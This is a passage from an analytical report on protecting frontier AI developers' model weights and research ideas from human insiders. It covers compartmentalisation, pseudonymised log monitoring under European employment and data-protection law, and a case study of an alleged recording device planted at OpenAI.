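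The position had not changed by August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again covers weight security and reviews of code changes but still excludes sophisticated insiders. Faisal reports that it describes the company's security for its more capable models as not good enough. It also states that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard.

In law, an admission like this gives the developer an honest reason to monitor the people its controls cannot stop, but only those people. It also raises the question of which stronger controls the developer has postponed.

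### Why research ideas resist control

Model weights are one file, while a research idea may exist in many forms at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads. Someone can steal the code, copy the document or get a developer to talk, and a control on one of these does not protect the others.

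Some of the most valuable ideas are very small. The attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call, and Thiergart made the same point about secrets that amount to a couple of lines of code. A cap on outgoing data cannot stop a theft that small. Losing a training method can still be worse than losing a model's weights, because the weights give a rival one model and the method may improve every model it builds afterwards.

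Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence. This means dividing sensitive work so that few people know all of it. The company decides which ideas are sensitive, lists who may know each one, and stores each group's code and documents separately. At level 4 it also encrypts each group's material separately, so that a spy hired into one group learns only what that group knows. Leak investigations also start with fewer suspects.

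Compartments also involve some surveillance. The level 3 measures include monitoring information that flows between groups, and if that covers chats and emails, the developer will be monitoring the content of ordinary work conversations. A developer can limit the monitoring to files moving between the separate stores. The membership lists are also sensitive because they show who is working on what. AI assistants need the same restrictions as their users, since a coding assistant with access to all the company's code could reveal a restricted method to an engineer outside the group.

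Compartments would do little to stop leaks through conversation. The experts consulted for the study thought the greatest danger was human contact, including bribery, planted job candidates and employees who say too much at a conference or party. They rated some routes, such as former employees and deception of staff, as feasible even for the least capable attackers.

### Delays, mistakes and administrators

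Strict access controls slow work down. If 50 engineers each made two requests a day and waited 15 minutes for each approval, they would lose 25 working hours a day in total. An engineer repairing a fault at three in the morning may find nobody awake to approve a request, so the system needs an emergency route that grants access at once and triggers a review the next day.

Keeping information in separate compartments hinders research, because researchers combine ideas from different fields and learn from each other's failures. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation typical of American government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found broad agreement among their experts that strong measures are costly and that strong attackers make them necessary, but the experts disagreed about whether the protection is worth it. It probably isn't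 for an idea that rivals will discover within weeks. Secrecy between teams also means fewer people could notice a skipped safety test.

Controls can also fail through ordinary mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors who reached Mythos Preview were a few people at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider told Anthropic in April 2026. The company contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

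Security controls are hardest to apply to the administrators who run them. An administrator may be able to add a name to the access list, raise the limit on outgoing data or switch off a log, and so could steal without having to defeat the system. The developer can require two people for any change to the controls, and divide the powers so that whoever manages the keys cannot also manage the storage. It should send the logs to a store that the administrators cannot edit. Administrators could still abuse the powers they keep, and a company with only a few of them may not have enough people to separate the roles.

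### What is left for monitoring

Someone still has to read the logs that the controls produce, which include records of access to the weights, approvals of copies, releases of decryption keys and changes to the controls. These logs cover few people and few events, and the developer can check most of them against fixed rules. The contractors' unauthorised use went on for weeks, which shows what can happen when nobody acts on activity that a system could have recorded.

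Closer monitoring is best justified for the administrators and engineers who can legitimately reach the weights. Behaviour analytics works poorly for this group because opening the weight files is normal for them. A developer could instead record the commands they type on the servers holding the weights. The recording would show an unusual copy command as it happened and would contain nothing from their laptops, email or web browsers.

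Code and ordinary research documents are harder to protect than weights but easier to protect than ideas. Engineers need local copies, so the developer cannot block copying altogether, but it can block uploads to personal accounts and set alerts for unusually large transfers. A single file taken out among a normal day's transfers would still get through.

Technical controls do almost nothing to stop staff from leaking ideas they remember or photographing a screen, and broader monitoring would miss most of these leaks too. To prevent them, employers depend mostly on confidentiality agreements, training, and careful conversations with departing staff.

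## Monitoring that can stay lawful, tested on the OpenAI recording-device case

Even with strong technical controls, a developer has to read some logs, and occasionally an entry will point to an employee. European law lets the developer identify that person, as long as it proceeds in steps and can justify each one. No regulator has approved the four-stage procedure below as a whole. Courts and regulators have set the principles behind it, but the specific thresholds and time limits are matters of judgement.

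### Four stages from a log entry to a decision

In the first stage, the developer logs access to a short written list of critical systems, which might include the model weight store, the service that releases decryption keys, the log settings and the server room doors. Analysts see codes instead of names. Software flags entries that match fixed rules, such as an unapproved account reading the weights or more than 20 gigabytes leaving in a day. The developer can show these rules to staff and a works council in advance, and the software doesn't score anyone's ordinary working pattern. Most alerts should be resolved at this stage. If the approval system uses the same codes as the log, an analyst can match a large copy to an approved request without learning who made it.

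Revealing a name is the second stage. Two people from different departments, such as a security investigator and an employment lawyer, must agree that the alert meets a threshold written beforehand. "Any copy of the weights to an unmanaged device" is a usable threshold, but "suspicious behaviour" is too broad because almost any alert would meet it. The two record the entry, the threshold and their reasons. The data protection officer should not be one of them, because the officer has to check such decisions later and the GDPR bars that officer from tasks that create a conflict of interest. An urgent alert does not justify skipping this stage, since the system can lock the account while it is still identified only by a code.

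The third stage is an investigation of one person. A written decision states the facts behind the suspicion, the systems to search, the period to cover and an end date, perhaps two weeks away. Investigators start with records the company already holds. They make new recordings only if those records leave the question open, and they read messages last. If they notice something unrelated, such as long lunches, they leave it out of the file. Including it would repeat the Irish hospice's mistake in *Doolin*.

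In the fourth stage, the developer tells the person what it examined and why, as soon as this no longer endangers the investigation. It shows the evidence and considers the reply before deciding anything. If the explanation holds, the developer deletes the file and keeps only a short entry with the date, the rule and the outcome, to count how often each rule was wrong. It should also tell people when it has cleared them. The law is unsettled on whether this is always required when staff have already received a general notice, but the employee can ask for the data anyway.

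Suppose the rules raise 40 alerts a year among the 50 people who can reach the weights, and analysts match 30 of those alerts to approved requests. The two approvers review the other 10 and reveal perhaps five names, two of which lead to an investigation. A developer should collect real figures to replace these invented ones, because a rule whose alerts never reach the second stage is probably not worth keeping.

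Under settled law, the employer needs a legal basis, must give notice, must carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high, and in Munich needs a works council's agreement. But no statute requires private employers to use codes or two approvers. The GDPR mentions pseudonymisation (replacing names with reversible codes) as one example of a suitable safeguard, and an employer could choose others.

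### How coded alerts work

A code has to stay the same long enough for software to connect one person's actions, without telling the analyst who that person is. A public scrambling formula, known as a hash, is not enough. The same account name always produces the same code, so anyone with the staff list can scramble all 3,000 names in a fraction of a second and compare the results. The developer therefore adds a secret key:

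code = H(key, account name, month)

H is the scrambling formula. A department other than security holds the key and runs the service that replaces names with codes before analysts receive the records. Without the key, analysts can't use the staff list to match codes to names.

Including the month gives everyone a new code each month, which stops analysts from building a long history of one person. It also hides slow thefts. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's documents over about a year, and monthly codes would have made his activity look like that of a dozen different people. The key service can partly solve this by keeping a running total for each account and raising an alert when the year's total passes a limit.

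Cryptography can also enforce the threshold for revealing a name. In 2000 Joachim Biskup and Ulrich Flegel, computer scientists at the University of Dortmund, proposed attaching an encrypted fragment of the user's identity to each suspicious log entry. Software can recover the identity only after it has collected enough fragments. Their scheme uses secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The same method can require two departments to act together to reveal a name.

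Suppose the secret is the number 42. The system picks a random number, say 17, and calculates three shares from the formula 42 + 17x, always keeping the remainder after division by 101:

- for x = 1, the share is 59
- for x = 2, the share is 76
- for x = 3, the share is 93

The security department gets 59, the legal department gets 76, and the spare goes into a safe. By combining their shares, the departments can see that the numbers rise by 17 each time, so the secret is 59 − 17 = 42. One share alone reveals nothing, because a share of 59 fits every possible secret from 0 to 100, depending on the random number chosen. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits. Each name should have its own secret, because otherwise looking up one person would unlock the whole staff list.

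Germany already has a comparable rule in the public sector. Its federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, analyses logs from government networks, and coded names can be restored only if the agency's president orders it. The Swiss regulator also advises analysing logs in stages and leaving names until last.

Coded logs are still personal data for the developer, since it holds the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A security analyst at the developer will rarely be in that position, because the analyst can check the staff directory and the office calendar.

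Replacing names with codes fails most often in small teams. Suppose the 50 people with access to the weights are spread over three offices, four job types and three shifts. That makes 36 combinations, with an average of 1.4 people in each, so an alert that shows the office, job and shift practically identifies the person. Patterns can identify people in much larger groups. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users. A badge log consists of such points. Names also appear in file paths, device names and the text of requests.

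The developer can make people harder to identify from coded logs by showing analysts only the fields that a rule needs, and only the date unless the hour matters. If only three administrators run the key service, replacing their names with codes won't hide who they are. The developer should then treat that log as if it carried names, tell the administrators so, and have someone outside their team review it.

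### How long to keep footage and logs

The GDPR sets no fixed retention periods, so employers rely on regulators' guidance. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices advise deleting most footage after a few days and call for a stronger justification for keeping it beyond 72 hours. German regulators also use 72 hours as their benchmark. The Swiss authority has recommended about 24 hours as a rule, while the French CNIL allows up to a month but considers a few days enough in most cases. In 2021, the CNIL recommended keeping security logs for six months to a year. An employer with a good written reason can depart from these recommendations.

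The periods in the table are a judgement about what a frontier developer could defend.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor footage | 72 hours, or about ten days outside rooms for confidential meetings | Cameras record everyone who walks past |
| Entries to server rooms and executive rooms | 90 days | An entry shows only a card, a door and a time |
| Access to the weights, and large transfers out | One year | Slow thefts show up only over months |
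| Questions to an internal AI assistant | 30 days | Staff may type anything into it |
| Alerts with an innocent explanation | 30 days after the check | A longer record would keep suspicion alive |

After an incident, the developer can copy the records for the corridor and dates involved and keep them until the dispute ends. Automatic deletion continues for everything else.

### The recording device at OpenAI

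In October 2026 the Department of Justice announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer, who joined the company in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. The account below consists mainly of prosecutors' allegations.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the evidence, which an FBI agent set out in an affidavit, a sworn statement to the court. Around mid-August, the engineer allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a continuous audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. The agent attributed these requests to the engineer, partly because the account referred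 to his own chatbot account and shared identifiers with it. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

On or about 28 September, the engineer allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, which they used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card.

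The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the engineer nearby on ten days in September. On the 28th he was there from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. OpenAI and the FBI began cooperating, and by 5 October the room had a camera, although it is unclear which of them installed it. That day it filmed a man, whom prosecutors identify as the engineer, checking behind the television.

The same day, he left a bag in a printer room. OpenAI's security staff searched it, found his wallet, his ID and a second circuit board of the same make, and removed the board. He collected the bag from lost property around noon the next day. He then complained in writing that a credit card, about $500 in cash and several other items had been stolen.

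The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia with his wife and son. OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

It is uncertain what the recorder captured because examiners could not recover or decrypt any file from its memory card. But prosecutors later said they found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). If so, a device installed around the 28th cannot have made the earlier recordings, and whatever made them went unnoticed for weeks.

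Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. The upload allegation changes what the case shows about monitoring, because a log of outgoing transfers could have recorded the uploads, and a block on personal storage accounts might have prevented them.

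Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. According to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, they alleged in October that he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with someone in the Saudi royal family and that the Saudi government had booked the family's flights. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, and the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, at first kept him in jail as a flight risk.

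On 24 November Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that the engineer has to pay half the bond himself and that three friends are guaranteeing the rest. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case.

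### What storage limits would have erased

OpenAI could review records from the whole of September. An office following European guidance might have had far fewer records left when staff found the recorder on the 30th.

| Storage period | Corridor footage left on 30 September | Assistant queries from mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 29 and 30 September; the alleged day of installation is gone | Gone |
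| 72 hours | 27 to 30 September; at least six of the ten days are gone | Gone |
| 30 days | The whole month | Gone |
| 90 days | The whole month | Kept |

A 72-hour limit would have preserved footage of the most important day only because staff found the device within about two days. A developer can instead match the storage period to how often it inspects its rooms. If it searches the executive rooms every Friday, ten days of footage from the corridor outside covers the time since the last search, with a few days to spare. The search schedule gives the developer a specific reason to exceed 72 hours, which "security" alone does not. The developer can also fit a badge lock on the door and disable the television's USB ports. The lock may stop an intruder, and its log intrudes on passers-by far less than a camera does.

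Losing the assistant queries would have mattered less. Anyone organising a meeting might ask which rooms hold six people, so the queries were useful only after other evidence had pointed to the engineer. Keeping every employee's questions for three months to preserve that kind of evidence is probably disproportionate.

In Germany, a court might still consider footage that the employer should have deleted. In the 2023 foundry case, the employer had said it would keep footage for only 96 hours, but the Federal Labour Court told the lower court to consider much older recordings from a visible camera. The data protection authority could still fine an employer for keeping such footage.

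### Each step in London, Munich and Zurich

The table assumes OpenAI did all this as a private employer in each city. "Lawful" means the rule is reasonably settled. The other entries are informed judgements, because no court has ruled on facts like these.

| Step | London | Munich | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking corridor footage | Lawful with notice | Lawful with notice and works council agreement | Lawful with notice, if the cameras do not film people at their desks |
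| Searching the engineer's assistant queries | Probably lawful | Probably lawful once the footage pointed to him | Probably lawful once the footage pointed to him |
| Hiding a camera in the room | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if the works council agreed | Uncertain |
| Searching the bag | Doubtful beyond finding its owner | Probably unlawful beyond finding its owner | Doubtful beyond finding its owner |

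**Corridor footage.** The employer needs signs at the cameras and a staff notice that lists investigating security incidents among the cameras' purposes. Investigators should begin with the hours around the installation and widen the search only if they see someone with no reason to be there. The footage is only a lead, because anyone with a desk on that corridor would appear near the room on most working days. The employer therefore has to compare the engineer with his neighbours before treating his ten days near the room as suspicious. Running facial recognition over the month's footage would be quicker, but it would process the biometric data of everyone who walked past.

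Questions typed into an AI assistant are content, so the notice must tell staff that the company stores them and may search them in an investigation. A notice that gives fixing faults as the only purpose is too narrow. British interception law also covers signals between a person and a machine, so a London office should probably give the same warning as it does for email. In Munich, the employer must write down the facts that make this engineer a suspect before it searches. In all three cities, it should search only for questions about rooms and meetings over a limited period. Scanning everyone's questions about meeting rooms would mostly flag people who organise meetings.

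The case also involved a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife. It is not publicly known which company's chatbot it was, but an AI developer could both employ a suspect and provide his family's chatbot. Its security team should not look up a relative's conversations for a staff investigation, because the relative is not an employee and customers gave the company that data to receive a service. If investigators think the account matters, they should tell the police that it exists and wait for a legal order.

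The hidden camera resembles the Spanish supermarket case more than any other step does, and the employer's grounds were stronger here. Staff had found a physical device, whoever planted it would probably come back for it, and a warning would have defeated the camera's purpose. The camera also ran for at most five days before it filmed the man behind the television.

The employer would still need an impact assessment and a senior manager's written approval, and in London its staff policy should already say when it may monitor covertly. German courts accept suspicion of a limited group rather than a single person, but the employer also needs the works council's agreement. A works agreement can set out an emergency procedure in advance, with one or two council members sworn to secrecy. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court accepted a hidden camera in a cash room where staff spent little time,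 but people sit in a conference room for hours, and filming someone's private sphere can be a criminal offence.

The employer would improve its position in all three cities by closing the room for "repairs" and moving the meetings elsewhere, so that the camera films only people who have no reason to enter. It should point the camera at the television and leave the sound off. In Germany and Switzerland, secretly recording other people's conversations is a crime, so an employer that recorded sound would be committing the offence it was investigating.

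Security staff may open a lost bag to find out whose it is, and here they learned that from the wallet and ID. After that, they were searching a suspect's belongings. British employers have no general right to do this without consent, which usually means a clause in the contract. In Germany, the rules on employee data cover physical searches as well as computer records. In 2013 the Federal Labour Court refused to consider evidence from a secret search of an employee's locker, reasoning that the employer could have searched it in his presence. Once the staff had found the ID, it would have been safer to stop searching, lock the bag away and call the police.

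The complaint about stolen items is unproven, but an employer can answer such a claim only if two people opened the bag together and listed its contents. Once the board was removed, its owner also knew that someone had found it.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI heard the engineer's side before dismissing him. In Munich, an employer must let an employee respond before dismissing them on suspicion. The employer usually has about a week from learning the facts to hear the employee and two weeks to dismiss without notice, and it must also consult the works council. In London, an employee with 15 months' service could not have brought an ordinary unfair dismissal claim in October 2026 because the qualifying period was two years, but that is due to fall to six months in January 2027. Swiss employers can dismiss at once for a serious breach, but they must act within days and may owe compensation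 if a court finds the reason inadequate. An employer in any of these places could suspend the engineer on full pay while it heard his side.

### What only the police may do

OpenAI could not reach the most serious evidence in its case, which included the audio files on the engineer's personal computer, the chatbot account, the WhatsApp messages and the flight bookings. An employer may not search a home, seize a private device or use deception to get into an employee's accounts. It may preserve and examine its own logs, footage and equipment, question the employee, and suspend access. Within these limits it can pass evidence of a possible crime to the police, and the preamble to the GDPR recognises doing so as a legitimate interest.

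Stricter rules apply once the police take over or direct the monitoring, so the rules for a camera in the conference room depend partly on who put it there. In 2018 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court excluded footage that police had recorded with a hidden camera at a company. Management had agreed to the recording, but the police also needed a prosecutor's order and a court's approval. An employer should therefore not install a camera at an officer's informal request. It should ask for the legal authority in writing, or make and document its own decision beforehand.

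Whether planting a recorder is a crime also depends on where the office is. German law punishes using a listening device or attempting to use one. Swiss law has a similar offence, but the authorities normally act only if someone who was recorded files a complaint. England has no general offence of bugging a room, so the police would probably need evidence of a different offence, such as unlawfully obtaining personal data or helping a foreign power. A London office could still treat planting the device as gross misconduct and investigate it, but the police might not respond as quickly.

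A developer should call the police when any of the following is true:

- it finds a physical device, or signs that a foreign state is involved
- the evidence it needs is in someone's home, phone or private accounts
- the suspect seems about to leave the country or destroy evidence
- the next internal step, such as an interview, would alert the suspect.

The employer does not need proof by then, and it can seek advice before making a formal report. German police must investigate a crime once they learn of it, but the domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, can advise companies in confidence. The suspect's nationality is not a reason to contact the authorities. A one-way ticket might be, but an employer would rarely know about one, and it should not search for flight bookings by staff it does not suspect.

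In the OpenAI case, the time to call was 30 September, when staff unplugged the recorder. The company had a device, a date and several days of footage, and did not yet need to know anyone's name.
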